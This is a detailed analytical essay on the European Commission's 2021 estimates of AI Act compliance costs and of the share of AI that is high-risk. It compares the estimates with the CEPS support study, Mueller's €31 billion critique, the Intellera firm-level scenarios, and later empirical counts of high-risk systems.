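# The European Commission's 2021 estimates of AI Act compliance costs and of the share of AI that is high-risk

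## What the Commission estimated in 2021 and how it reached the figures

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it became law in 2024. With the proposal, the Commission published its *Impact Assessment* (2021), which compares policy options and estimates what each would cost. The *Impact Assessment* forecasts that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be "high-risk", the category whose requirements cost businesses most, and that meeting those requirements would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 per system.

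Both forecasts depend on how the proposed law sorted AI systems. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring of citizens by public authorities. A provider (the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market) could sell a high-risk system only if the system met requirements on training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. For chatbots and deepfakes, the proposal required only that people be told they were dealing with a machine or with faked content. All other AI faced no new obligations, though firms could sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

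The annexes to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) set out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first, based on product safety law, applies to safety components of products that an outside body must already check under any of twelve EU acts, which cover products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. Safety components of cars, aircraft, trains and similar products also count as high-risk, but the new requirements apply to them only once the EU writes them into the sector's own rules. The second is a list of uses that covers remote biometric identification in public places, the dispatch of emergency services, the running of roads and utilities, school admissions and exams, hiring and managing workers, credit scoring, social benefits, policing and border control, and the courts.

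The Commission took its cost data from an outside study by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, done for the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study is easy to confuse with the Commission's impact assessment, since both date from April 2021 and have nearly the same title. But the study has its own web page, the European Commission's *Study supporting the impact assessment of the AI regulation*, and its legal notice attributes the views in it to the authors alone. For 2025, Renda and colleagues put the cost of regulating high-risk AI at €1.45 billion. Using the same unit costs, the Commission estimated €100 million to €500 million, plus about €100 million for outside checks.

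### The price of one AI unit

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, which many governments use to estimate the administrative costs of regulation. The analyst lists the tasks that a rule requires, takes the time for each task from a standard table, and multiplies it by an hourly wage. Here the table came from the German government, and the wage was €32, Eurostat's average for the information and communication sector. The list of tasks came from the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, because the law had not been written yet.

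AI systems range from simple chatbots to software that reads medical scans, so the authors based their cost estimate on an average system, the "AI unit", which costs €170,000 to develop. This is the euro equivalent of $200,000, the midpoint of a range of $100,000 to $300,000 for which they cite price guides on the websites of three firms, WebFX, Azati and Quytech. An AI unit measures spending, so a single system that costs €340,000 to build counts as two units. The authors considered the exact value secondary because they wanted a percentage of development cost that they could apply to the whole market.

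| Requirement | Staff hours at €32 | Other costs | Total | Where the Commission put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | none | €2,763 | Supplier |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37 | €3,200 (5% of a data officer's year) | €4,390 | Supplier |
| Provision of information | 113 | none | €3,627 | Supplier |
| Human oversight | 27 | €6,400 (10% of a data scientist's year), €500 software | €7,764 | User |
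| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €3,200 (5% of a data scientist's year), €5,000 security testing | €10,733 | Normal business practice |
| All five | 343 | €18,300 | €29,277 | |

The estimated compliance costs add up to 17% of the value of an AI unit. This figure is for a firm that does not yet meet any of the requirements, and Renda and colleagues made a separate deduction for what firms already do.

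The wage looks like the weakest number in the table. At a workshop on 7 October 2020, most of the experts present told the study team that €32 was too low for AI specialists. Renda and colleagues kept it, arguing that the objectors worked in richer member states and that an EU average was a reasonable reference point. That is a fair answer about differences between countries, but it does not address the pay of specialists, who earn more than the average employee of their sector in any country. The choice matters because staff time makes up about €23,800 of the €29,277, and all of the three items that the Commission counted as supplier costs. Raising the wage by half, to €48, would increase the Commission's figure for those items from €6,000–€7,000 to €9,000–€10,500.

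It is also unclear how often a firm would pay this cost. Renda and colleagues describe the €29,277 as annual, and parts of it, such as the data officer's salary, clearly recur each year. The Commission counted the suppliers' portion as a one-off cost per application, and its annexes give no reason for the change.

### From €29,277 to €6,000–7,000

The Commission kept all five cost items but assigned only data, documentation and information to the supplier. These three total €10,780, which the Commission rounded to "around €10 000".

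The European Commission left out the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy because a firm that sells AI has to make sure its product works anyway. It argued that counting this cost would make sense only if a large share of providers sold inaccurate or fragile systems, and it knew of no evidence that they did. This argument is persuasive for accuracy, but less so for some of the other tasks that Renda and colleagues priced under the same heading, because many firms could sell a working product without doing them. These tasks include tests against adversarial inputs (data altered to fool the system), audits by outside experts, and an explanation of the accuracy measure that a layperson can follow.

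The Commission assigned the €7,764 cost of human oversight to the user, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its own work, which the final law calls the deployer. This is reasonable, since the cost falls mostly there, but a note under the Commission's summary table states that the aggregate figures exclude it. The Commission put oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each deployer that needs it. If 10% of AI units were high-risk and each had one deployer, the missing amount would be roughly €200 million to €300 million a year, about as much as the Commission's whole estimate for suppliers at that share. Systems with many deployers would add more.

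The last step was to deduct the business-as-usual factor, the share of the cost that firms would incur even without the law. Renda and colleagues had no survey of current practice, so they estimated this share from data intensity, a measure of how heavily each sector relies on data. They assumed a deduction of half the compliance cost for IT, the best-prepared sector, and scaled the other sectors' deductions by their data intensity relative to IT. Transport, about 11% as data-intensive as IT, got a deduction of a little under 6%. The average deduction across the economy was 9% for 2020.

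They then assumed that the other sectors would catch up. They expected the EU to enact the law in 2022, so preparedness would rise slowly at first and fast from 2023, and the average discount would reach 36% by 2025. The Commission rounded this to a third and reduced the suppliers' €10,780 by that share, which gives €6,000 to €7,000 "by 2025". The 2020 discount would have given about €9,800. The label "business as usual" doesn't fit the reduction well, because most of it is a forecast of how quickly firms would learn, some of it after the law was already in place.

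The Commission may also have deducted the same thing twice. Renda and colleagues applied their 36% discount to all five requirements together, which lowered the cost of an AI unit by €10,648, from €29,277 to €18,629, or 11% of the unit's value. Leaving out robustness and accuracy, on the argument that firms do this work anyway, lowers the cost by almost the same amount, €10,733. The Commission did both. One could defend this by saying that data intensity mainly indicates how well firms handle data and records, so the discount belongs on those costs in any case, but Renda and colleagues did not use it that way.

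The Commission described its result as "roughly 4-5%" of the €170,000 unit. The calculated share is 3.5% to 4.1%, so the rounding here weakened the Commission's own case.

### From one system to the whole economy

Forecasts of AI investment in the EU in 2025 ranged from €30 billion to €65 billion. To estimate the total compliance cost, the European Commission applied its 4–5% figure to the upper forecast, which gives about €3 billion if the law covered every AI application. If it covered only 5% to 15% of applications, the cost would be €100 million to €500 million.

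The Commission presented these sums as upper limits, and some of its reasons are sound. It used the high forecast of investment, and the low one would halve the result. The Standard Cost Model assumes that a firm must act on every requirement, but a firm that already meets a requirement pays nothing extra for it. The Commission added that makers of high-risk systems take more care than the average firm, whatever the law requires, because the public is watching them. However, the sums assume a €32 wage and leave out oversight, so actual costs could exceed them.

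Providers of high-risk systems would also face verification costs, because each system has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements. Under the proposal, most providers of systems on the list of uses would do this check themselves, at no external cost. A notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to do such checks, would be needed mainly for safety components of products and for remote biometric identification. The Commission estimated that a notified body's review of one system's documents would take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. It assumed that 5% of all AI would need such a review, which gave a total of about €100 million. Audits of the provider's quality management system (its documented procedures for design, testing and monitoring) would cost another €1,000 to €2,000 a day. The Commission left out the cost of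 setting up a quality management system because it expected these firms to have one already.

### Where the 5% to 15% came from

The whole aggregate estimate scales with the high-risk share, which has the thinnest support of any number in the calculation. The Commission conceded that it could not estimate the costs precisely, because the legislator had not yet decided the list of high-risk applications. It said that high-risk status was for "exceptional circumstances", and that "one could estimate" from this a share of no more than 5% to 15%. The Commission inferred this range only from the intention that the category should be small, with no data or reference to support it.

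The support study does not supply the missing evidence, because Renda and colleagues only assumed that 10% of AI systems were high-risk. They wrote that "the actual proportion is unknown" and would depend on the definition. They added that the share would also depend partly on the regulation itself, because firms would react to it, some by avoiding regulated uses. The Commission's range is centred on the same 10%, but the Commission does not cite the study as its source.

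In Annex 5.4, the Commission explains how it chose the listed uses. It screened a large pool of candidates: 132 use cases from a report by the standards body ISO, proposals from the European Parliament, results from a pilot of the EU's ethics guidelines with more than 350 participants, and answers to its public consultation. It judged each candidate by criteria such as how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether they could opt out. The result was a table of nine groups of uses, with evidence for each. Even in this annex, the Commission did not report how many candidates it kept or how common the listed uses were among AI systems on the market.

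By my rough count, 11 of the 132 ISO cases (8%) appear in the table as evidence for a listed use, including two on credit scoring and four on infrastructure. That share is within the Commission's range, but the Commission did not make this argument, and I would not put much weight on it. Counting use cases gives a rare application the same weight as one that thousands of firms run, and this count leaves out the product-safety route.

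It is also unclear whether the percentage refers to applications or to spending. The Commission wrote of 5% to 15% "of all applications", but then multiplied the share by a sum of money. This calculation assumes that high-risk systems cost as much to build as other systems, an assumption that Renda and colleagues stated openly. If high-risk systems cost more, as a medical device may compared with a chatbot, then 10% of applications could account for much more than 10% of spending. A later count of systems can therefore test the forecast share without settling the forecast cost.

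### Why the support study's total is so much higher

Half of the €1.45 billion is compliance cost and half is conformity assessment, and the two halves exceed the Commission's figures for different reasons.

The compliance half is €726 million. This figure uses the upper market forecast of €66 billion for 2025, which amounts to about 390,000 AI units, and applies a compliance cost of €18,629 to a tenth of them. The Commission's method gives about €300 million at the same 10% share, mostly because it counted the cost to suppliers of three requirements, while Renda and colleagues counted five.

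The other half, €727 million, is the estimated cost of having a notified body assess every high-risk system. Renda and colleagues estimated that a full examination of a stand-alone system would cost €23,000: €4,800 for the provider's paperwork and €18,200 for the notified body's review, testing and audit. Where a product already had to be checked under other legislation, which they assumed was true in 70% of cases, they estimated that the AI part would add €16,800. The average is €18,660 per unit, about as much as the cost of complying with the requirements themselves.

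The proposal did not require this of most providers, so under the Commission's draft the second half of the €1.45 billion is much too high. Renda and colleagues also doubted the procedure. Their interviewees told them that notified bodies seldom, if ever, examine medical software in this way, because they lack the expertise and fear liability for defects they miss. Renda and colleagues concluded that such an examination of AI systems "does not seem feasible" with the skills and testing methods of the time. The compliance half is harder to dismiss, because anyone who counts deployers' costs, or thinks the law makes firms test more than they otherwise would, has reason to prefer a figure nearer to €726 million than to €300 million.

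### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's objections

The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments before the Commission can adopt a proposal, gave the first draft a negative opinion on 18 December 2020. Among other criticisms, reproduced in Annex 1, the Board said the draft did not show clearly how large the costs were for the kinds of AI that the law would regulate, or whether fixed costs could keep small firms out of the market. In reply, the Commission reworked the cost section and added comparisons with other EU laws. One comparison cited a survey in which 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on complying with data protection rules in the first year.

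After the Commission resubmitted the document on 22 February 2021, the Board returned to the cost figures. It asked the Commission to explain its method and sources, and to detail how and why its costs differed from those of the support study. The Commission responded by explaining the differences in Annex 4, where it defends its treatment of robustness, oversight and quality management systems. It says it rounded all the figures because its assumptions allow only rough estimates, and figures exact to the euro would look more precise than the method could justify. Annex 4 does not mention the study's total of €1.45 billion or explain why a range of 5% to 15% replaced the study's 10%. The Board does not ask where the high-risk share came from in any of its comments in Annex 1.

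## Rival calculations of what compliance would cost

In July 2021, three months after the Commission published its proposal, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) gave a much larger estimate. Benjamin Mueller wrote that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry US think tank. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he added that a small firm with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

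Both figures come from the support study by Renda and colleagues, though Mueller attributed them to the Commission's impact assessment. The argument that followed was therefore about how to use a single cost model, and readers can check much of it by adding up rows in the study's tables.

### The €31 billion

Renda and colleagues projected that compliance costs in the EU would rise from €2.7 billion in 2021 to €11.4 billion in 2025, for a five-year total of €31.3 billion. This projection uses their higher market forecast, includes every AI system, and deducts nothing for work that firms do anyway. Mueller's press release gives a slightly lower figure for 2025, €10.9 billion, but the totals match closely enough to leave little doubt that the study was the source.

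The Commission's proposal put these requirements on high-risk systems only, so that row does not describe it. The table below shows how the five-year total changes with the share of AI covered and the business-as-usual factor. The 35% row and the undiscounted 10% figure are simple multiples of totals in the study.

| Share of AI covered | No deduction | With the business-as-usual factor |
|---|---|---|
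| 100% (Mueller's total) | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35% (Mueller's estimate of the high-risk part of the economy) | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 10% (assumption of Renda and colleagues) | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

Coverage changes the total tenfold, while the deduction lowers it by less than a quarter. The €2.4 billion estimate is high in some respects, because it uses the higher market forecast (the lower one gives €1.0 billion) and starts in 2021, a year before Renda and colleagues expected the law to take effect. But it leaves out conformity assessment. With a notified body checking every high-risk system, their five-year total is €4.4 billion, still a seventh of Mueller's.

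CEPS, the think tank behind the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, published on 24 September 2021. It found two errors in the €31 billion estimate: Mueller had applied compliance costs to all AI investment, though only high-risk systems would incur them, and he had applied the full 17% to firms that already met some of the requirements. A Commission official made the same two points to the news site Tech Monitor and called Mueller's findings "flawed".

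Mueller stood by his €31 billion estimate. He told Tech Monitor that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary and that the sectors with high-risk uses made up as much as 35% of the European economy. The 10% was in fact the study's figure, though he was right that nobody had evidence for it. But his defence doesn't support €31 billion, because his own method would give €11 billion if 35% of AI were high-risk.

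The 35% is also a poor measure of the high-risk share. Mueller added up whole sectors, including education, finance, health and IT, whereas the proposal listed particular uses. CEPS pointed out that in education the list covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. Counting sectors can also understate the share, since a factory that screens job applicants with AI uses a high-risk system in a sector that Mueller left out. But most AI in the sectors he counted would have fallen outside the list, so 35% is probably too high.

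In December 2021, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) made a better argument for a higher total in *More Than Meets The AI*. They argued that the proposal defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software. If they were right, the AI spending forecasts that Renda and colleagues used would miss some of the software the law covered, so 10% of those forecasts would be too low a base for calculating the total.

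The forecast of a fall in investment has the same weakness as the €31 billion figure. A firm whose AI is not high-risk has no new compliance cost to deter it from investing, and the Commission thought some providers might shift their investment towards uses that are not high-risk.

The two sides also argued about the business-as-usual factor. The Commission official repeated the impact assessment's argument that firms would make their systems robust and accurate even without the law. Mueller told Tech Monitor that, if so, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". This is a fair challenge to the Commission's case as a whole, because the more firms already do, the less the law costs and the less it changes. But it isn't a reason to count work firms already do as a cost of the law. A rule can cost careful firms very little and still be worth having because of the careless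 ones, which is roughly what the official answered.

CEPS conceded at the end of its reply that costs under the final law could turn out higher or lower, and that researchers could reasonably challenge both the 10% share and the unit costs. It also said the 10% was consistent with the Commission's range of 5% to 15%, but this gives the figure little support because both were assumptions.

Mueller's apparent confusion of the two documents matters because they cover different costs. In a short 2021 analysis, *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson pointed out that the Commission took most of its figures from the study but excluded some categories of cost. They concluded that readers must treat the documents as separate sources. The excluded categories include robustness, accuracy and human oversight, which together make up 63% of the study's cost per AI unit.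 The Commission also excluded the cost of setting up a quality management system, the item behind Mueller's figure for small firms.

### The cost of a quality management system

Renda and colleagues separately estimated what a firm would spend to bring one AI product to market by having a notified body audit its quality management system. The two column headings in their main table are swapped, so a firm that already has a system appears to pay more than one that doesn't. The table below uses the correct order, which is clear from their text.

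| Item | Firm sets up a new system | Firm upgrades its system |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up or upgrade | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Staff training | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Notified body's audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Information security system and its audit | €62,550 | €62,550 |
| Documentation of the system | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Documentation of one product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
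| Notified body's review of the product | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| One-off total | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Yearly cost | €71,400 | €71,400 |

The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Most of them come from two interviews with one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a firm of 100 employees launching one medical device. Renda and colleagues then showed his estimates to a workshop, where six of the eleven people who responded thought they were the most realistic. Medical devices are among the most tightly regulated products in the EU, so his estimates may be a poor guide to what a maker of recruitment software would spend.

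The yearly cost of €71,400 for firms that already have a system looks wrong even by the study's own reasoning. Of that amount, €62,400 is the salary of a full-time employee who keeps the system up to date. Renda and colleagues wrote that this cost is indistinguishable from business as usual for firms with an existing system, but they included it in their estimate for those firms. Without the salary, such a firm would pay €9,000 for the annual audit.

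CEPS said that Mueller's €400,000 differed from the study's numbers, and guessed that he had simply added €330,000 and €71,400. This objection is unfair, because Renda and colleagues did the same addition in their section on smaller firms, where they put the first-year cost at €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm of 100 employees with no existing system.

Mueller's actual mistake, as the Commission official told Tech Monitor, was to apply the €400,000 to a small business, which in the EU has fewer than 50 employees. Renda and colleagues had a formula for smaller firms, in which half of most one-off costs are fixed and the other half rise with the number of staff. For 50 employees it gives €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, so Mueller's maximum is about a quarter too high. He also compared a cost that falls mostly in the first year with a single year's profits, which makes the burden look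 permanent.

His concern about small firms still holds after the correction, because so much of the cost is fixed. The same formula gives roughly €177,000 to €252,000 for a firm of ten people, which is at least €17,000 per employee, compared with at most about €4,000 per employee for a firm of 100.

The official said that most of the companies concerned were already subject to product safety law and had quality management systems, so a firm that had to start from nothing would be a "truly exceptional case". According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, Commission staff said that counting the cost would be "misleading" for the same reason.

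This reasoning does not fit the proposal because, as CEPS noted, Article 16 required every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. In its impact assessment, the Commission gave reasons to expect one from only two groups of providers: makers of products that an outside body already checks, and suppliers of remote biometric identification. It gave none for firms that sell software for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams, although the duty applied to them too. Providers with an existing system would also still face a cost, contrary to the official's claim, since the study's figure for upgrading one starts at €117,750.

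Renda and colleagues had warned that many firms in lightly regulated industries might need a large one-off investment, which would act as a barrier to entry. They had also heard that software companies were having to certify quality management systems for the first time under the EU's new medical device rules, so the Commission's assumption was doubtful even in a sector with strict product safety law. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, later cited the study as evidence that the duty could hold back start-ups.

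The study's figures would still overstate the cost for many of these firms. Most providers of listed uses could assess their own systems and would not pay a notified body. Renda and colleagues included the information security system because they expected it to become best practice, and they thought it would cost less for products that handle no personal data. Without these items, a new quality management system and the paperwork for one product would cost about €95,000 to €195,000, plus €62,400 a year for the employee in charge.

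That is still many times the €6,000 to €7,000 the Commission estimated per system, although a firm can spread it over several products. If 1,000 firms had to set up a new system at this reduced price, the total would be €95 million to €195 million, a large addition to a forecast of €100 million to €500 million. Nobody in the dispute estimated how many such firms there were.

Mueller said that his figure accounted for the cost of a quality management system. The €400,000 does include that cost, but the €31 billion matches a row of the study that leaves it out.

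### One modelled firm, four totals

Mueller and the Commission mostly argued about costs to the whole economy. In *The AI Act*, a study that the consultancy Intellera published in November 2022, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues calculated in four ways what a single medium-sized provider would pay each year. Their model firm has 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenue of €23.2 million, of which it spends 15% on AI research and development.

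| Scenario | How they calculated the cost | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revenue ÷ €170,000, times €29,277 | €3,977,779 | 17.3% |
| 2 | R&D spending ÷ €170,000, times €29,277 | €610,947 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 4% of R&D spending, plus software and quality management fees | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| 3b | As in scenario 3, with publicly funded centres doing part of the work | €229,444 | 1.0% |

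Each total also includes a conformity assessment, at €16,800 in the first three scenarios and €13,300 in the last. (The published totals match revenue of €23.0 million, slightly less than the stated figure.)

The €3.98 million comes from applying the support study's method to the firm's entire revenue. Renda and colleagues assumed that AI developers break even, so that sales equal development costs. On that assumption, revenue of about €23 million corresponds to about 135 AI units, each of which has to comply. Compliance would take 71 full-time employees by the authors' conversion, which is more than the firm's total number of developers. It is hard to believe any firm would do this, so the result is better evidence against the break-even assumption than a forecast of costs.

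Pellegrino and colleagues rejected that assumption because AI revenue also pays for activities such as customer service and consulting, which have little to do with compliance. Using R&D spending instead reduces the number of units from 135 to 20, which alone lowers the total to €610,947. The correction would also affect the market-wide estimates, because Renda and colleagues and the Commission both multiplied their unit costs by the size of the whole AI market. If R&D made up 15% of that market as well, their totals would fall by 85%. Pellegrino and colleagues did not draw this conclusion, and the 15% is their own assumption, chosen from a range of 8% to 18% for companies that develop AI.

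The next drop, to €301,200, comes from replacing the €29,277 per unit with an assumption that compliance work costs 4% of R&D spending. This is the midpoint of a range of 2% to 6% that the authors attribute only to "the evidence collected". The change saves €456,000. They then added €146,400 a year in fees: €25,000 for data governance software, €50,000 for AI governance software and €71,400 for quality management. The total would be about €232,000 at 2% and €370,000 at 6%.

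Some of the apparent saving comes from what they counted. They treated the €71,400 from Renda and colleagues as a software fee, although in the support study it pays for an employee and an annual audit. They also left out the one-off cost of setting up the infrastructure. For a firm without a quality management system, the support study's figures would add at least €193,000 in the first year, though the two estimates overlap a little. The reported fall in staff needs, from 10.8 full-time employees to 2.75, is also exaggerated, because they converted the whole cost into staff time in scenario 2 but left out the fees in scenario 3.

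In the cheapest scenario, Pellegrino and colleagues assumed that European Digital Innovation Hubs, publicly funded centres that help small firms adopt technology, would do all of the documentation work and half of the work of providing information, and would cover 21% of the software and quality management fees. The firm saves about €72,000, but most of that cost shifts to whoever funds the hubs, since somebody still has to do the work. Society as a whole would save only if the hubs did the work more efficiently than each firm could alone, for instance by reusing templates and training. Pellegrino and colleagues expected such economies of scale but did not estimate them separately.

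All four totals leave out the risk management system, which the proposal required providers to run throughout a system's life. The support study's older list of requirements did not include it, and Pellegrino and colleagues left it out to keep their results comparable. They acknowledged that this probably made their totals lower than actual costs would be. Two other assumptions raise the totals. The model treats all of the firm's AI as high-risk, and scenarios 1 and 2 deduct nothing for business as usual. With the 36% deduction that Renda and colleagues expected by 2025, the €610,947 would fall to about €395,000.

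The highest total for one hypothetical firm is 17 times the lowest, and none of the totals is based on observed compliance spending. The rival calculations are also not independent, because Mueller, the Commission, and Pellegrino and colleagues all took inputs from the same support study. If two of them agreed on a number, that would be little evidence that it was right.

Models like these can rule out some totals and show which unknowns matter most. The €31 billion total is impossible for a law that covers only part of AI, whatever unit costs are assumed. For the economy as a whole, the high-risk share and the choice between revenue and R&D matter far more than the hourly wage. For a small firm, the biggest question is whether it already has a quality management system. But the models cannot show whether a typical provider will spend €7,000 or €300,000, because that depends on working hours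 and existing practices that nobody had measured.

Pellegrino and colleagues wrote that nobody had validated a link between compliance costs and either revenue or R&D spending. They proposed a panel of small providers and users from different member states. Researchers would list the panel's AI applications, sort them by risk and assess each one. To test the business-as-usual factor, the panel would need to start before the duties apply, because once firms have changed their procedures, it is hard to reconstruct what they would have done without the law.

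## Attempts to count how many AI systems are high-risk

Neither the support study's estimate that 10% of AI systems were high-risk nor the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% was based on evidence. In March 2022, Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked for evidence in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. He urged the two committees in charge of the law to have Parliament's own impact assessment unit write a substitute for the Commission's assessment. He asked whether the Commission had used the right method to arrive at 10%, and whether lawmakers should reduce the number of high-risk areas if the true share was higher.

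His own case for a higher share was weak. He repeated Mueller's 35%, which came from adding up whole sectors, and he treated Article 3's broad definition of AI as a definition of high-risk AI. But he also quoted the support study's statement that the 10% is a share of "total AI investments", which matters for every later count.

Parliament does not seem to have acted on the request. No substitute assessment of the AI Act appeared, and no public record of a decision has come to light. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee did, however, ask for a second assessment of the proposed AI liability directive, which the European Parliamentary Research Service produced. *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024) criticised the Commission's "abridged cost-benefit analysis". Voss was the rapporteur, or lead member, for that directive, according to the European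 Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. He led only on an advisory text for the AI Act, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), and this smaller role may explain why no similar assessment followed.

Outside researchers, mostly in Germany, did the counting instead. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues classified projects from a public database in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023). Three other counts come from two related organisations in Munich that promote the use of AI, the company appliedAI and the non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe. The company's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) asked startups in six countries to classify themselves, and its *AI Act* (2023) covers a library of AI uses in ordinary business departments. The largest count, the institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), covers 628 German startups.

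| Count | What it counted | Law applied | Who classified | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues | 514 AI products and projects | Commission's draft of April 2021 | Two computer scientists and a legal scholar | 31.1% | 21 further cases |
| appliedAI, 2022 | Main use case of 113 startups | Draft law | The startups themselves | About 33% | About 15% |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 examples of AI in business departments | Drafts of 2021 and 2022 | appliedAI | 18% | 40% |
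| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | Riskiest use case of 559 startups | Final law | Five language models, then two human reviewers | 25.4% | 69 further startups |

Every result is above 15%. How much that says about the Commission's forecast depends on what went into each sample.

### What the early samples contained

Hauer and colleagues began with 760 entries, as of autumn 2019, from Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-funded forum where anyone can describe their AI project. They removed duplicates, entries too vague to judge and entries with no recognisable AI. The three reviewers classified the rest separately, 50 at a time, and then met to settle their differences. Of the 514 cases they agreed on, 160 were high-risk, 39 had only transparency duties and 315 were low-risk.

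Medical devices make up 98 of the 160. Without them the share would be 62 out of 416, or 14.9%, just inside the Commission's range. The result therefore depends on how much of a country's AI is medical, which can't be determined from a database that people join by choice. The listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, account for only 25 cases, or 5% of the sample. Another 18 are parts of cars, ships, aircraft and the like, to which the draft's requirements did not directly apply. Excluding these 18 leaves 142 projects, or 28% of the sample, that would have faced the costs the Commission estimated.

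The 2023 count has almost the opposite bias, because appliedAI left out industry-specific uses and AI built into products. Its library holds 8 to 14 examples from each of ten departments, so human resources carries about as much weight as marketing, regardless of how much AI each department uses. Nine of the 19 high-risk systems are among the ten human resources examples. Of the 96 examples from the other nine departments, 10 are high-risk, or about 10%.

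Because 42 cases were unclear, appliedAI's result is a range of 18% to 58%. Many were unclear because the drafts left terms vague. Software that predicts when a machine will fail might be a "safety component" even though it is not part of the machine. A company legally required to look for money laundering might be acting on behalf of the police when it does so. Based on its discussions with EU institutions, appliedAI reported that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk, which would put the high-risk share much nearer to 18%. It also expected firms in doubt to classify their systems as high-risk to be safe. If they do, compliance spending will match the higher share, including spending the law does not require.

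The startup survey, from October and November 2022, has the least reliable classifications. It asked each firm which risk class its "flag-ship Use Case" would fall into, with "I am not sure" as an option. About a third chose high-risk. The AI news site ActuIA put the undecided at 15%, which accounts for the published range of 33% to 50%. Only 65% of the firms had looked at the AI Act before the survey, and appliedAI could not tell how well they understood it. Industry associations passed on the questionnaire, so firms worried about the law may have been more likely to reply. The survey report also argued for a policy change, urging lawmakers to narrow the criteria until the share came closer to 5% to 15%.

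In the same survey, half of the 63 firms that estimated the cost of compliance put it between €160,000 and €330,000, close to the support study's one-off cost for a firm with no quality management system. This only weakly supports the study's figure, since the firms had not done the work yet and some may have taken their estimates from the study.

Hauer and colleagues and appliedAI drew opposite conclusions from similar results. Hauer and colleagues classed 61% of their cases as low-risk and saw no sign that the law would over-regulate AI, though they warned that their percentages needed "a large grain of salt". For appliedAI, a high-risk share of a third was a reason to change the law. A share of 30% can look large next to the Commission's forecast, but that comparison does little to show whether 30% would be too much regulation.

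### The 2026 count of German startups

The appliedAI Institute for Europe took the 628 firms in its study from its own 2024 list of German AI startups. Startups apply to join the list or are nominated by partners, mostly venture capital firms and technology companies. They must have their headquarters in Germany, at least two full-time staff and, in most cases, be less than ten years old. The Bavarian government paid for the study.

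An OpenAI model with web search compiled a list of each startup's use cases from its public material, 2,451 in all, noting details such as the purpose, the sector, the people affected and whether safety was at stake. Five language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, then classified each use case, with reasons, under a prompt that turned the AI Act's rules into instructions. Each use case received the majority's label, or the lower risk class if there was a tie. Finally, two people independently checked the output. If either rejected a label, they discussed the case and could overrule it.

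Each startup counts once, under its riskiest use case. Of the 559 classifiable startups, 142 were high-risk, 147 had transparency duties and 270 were low-risk. The high-risk firms were concentrated in health, transport and human resources. Of the 111 startups that build generative AI, 14 (13%) were high-risk, compared with 29% of the others. The institute reports that the number of generative AI startups in Germany grew by 130% in a year, so the high-risk share in a newer sample could well be lower.

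The institute reports that its tool was 89.6% accurate, meaning that the final label matched the tool's for 501 of the 559 startups. This figure measures how often reviewers agreed with the tool, because they chose the final label after seeing the tool's. The team had also rewritten the prompt after finding errors in early checks, apparently on the same startups, so the test was not independent. In the study by Hauer and colleagues, people classified cases without seeing each other's answers, and any two of them agreed on only 68% to 74% of cases. Some of the gap may come from the institute's reviewers going along with the label they had been shown.

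Nearly all of the reviewers' corrections lowered a startup's risk class. The models marked 197 startups as high-risk, 35% of the total, and the reviewers moved 55 of these to a lower class. They moved only one startup up, from low-risk to transparency duties, and added none to the high-risk class. Perhaps the models missed no high-risk startups, since they leaned towards caution, but the study does not make clear how many use cases the reviewers saw. It mentions a review of every classification in one place and of "600-plus use cases", about one per startup, in another. If the reviewers checked only the use case that the models had ranked highest for each startup, they had little chance of finding a high-risk one that the models had missed.

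The 25.4% also leaves out the 69 startups that nobody could classify. If none of them is high-risk, the share falls to 142 out of 628, or 22.6%. If all of them are, it rises to 211 out of 628, or 33.6%. The upper bound is a little too high, because some of the 69 were never candidates for the high-risk class. For one news-scanning tool, for example, the only question was whether it generated text and so had transparency duties. Battery monitoring software, however, might be high-risk, because it might perform a safety function in a power grid or in a regulated product.

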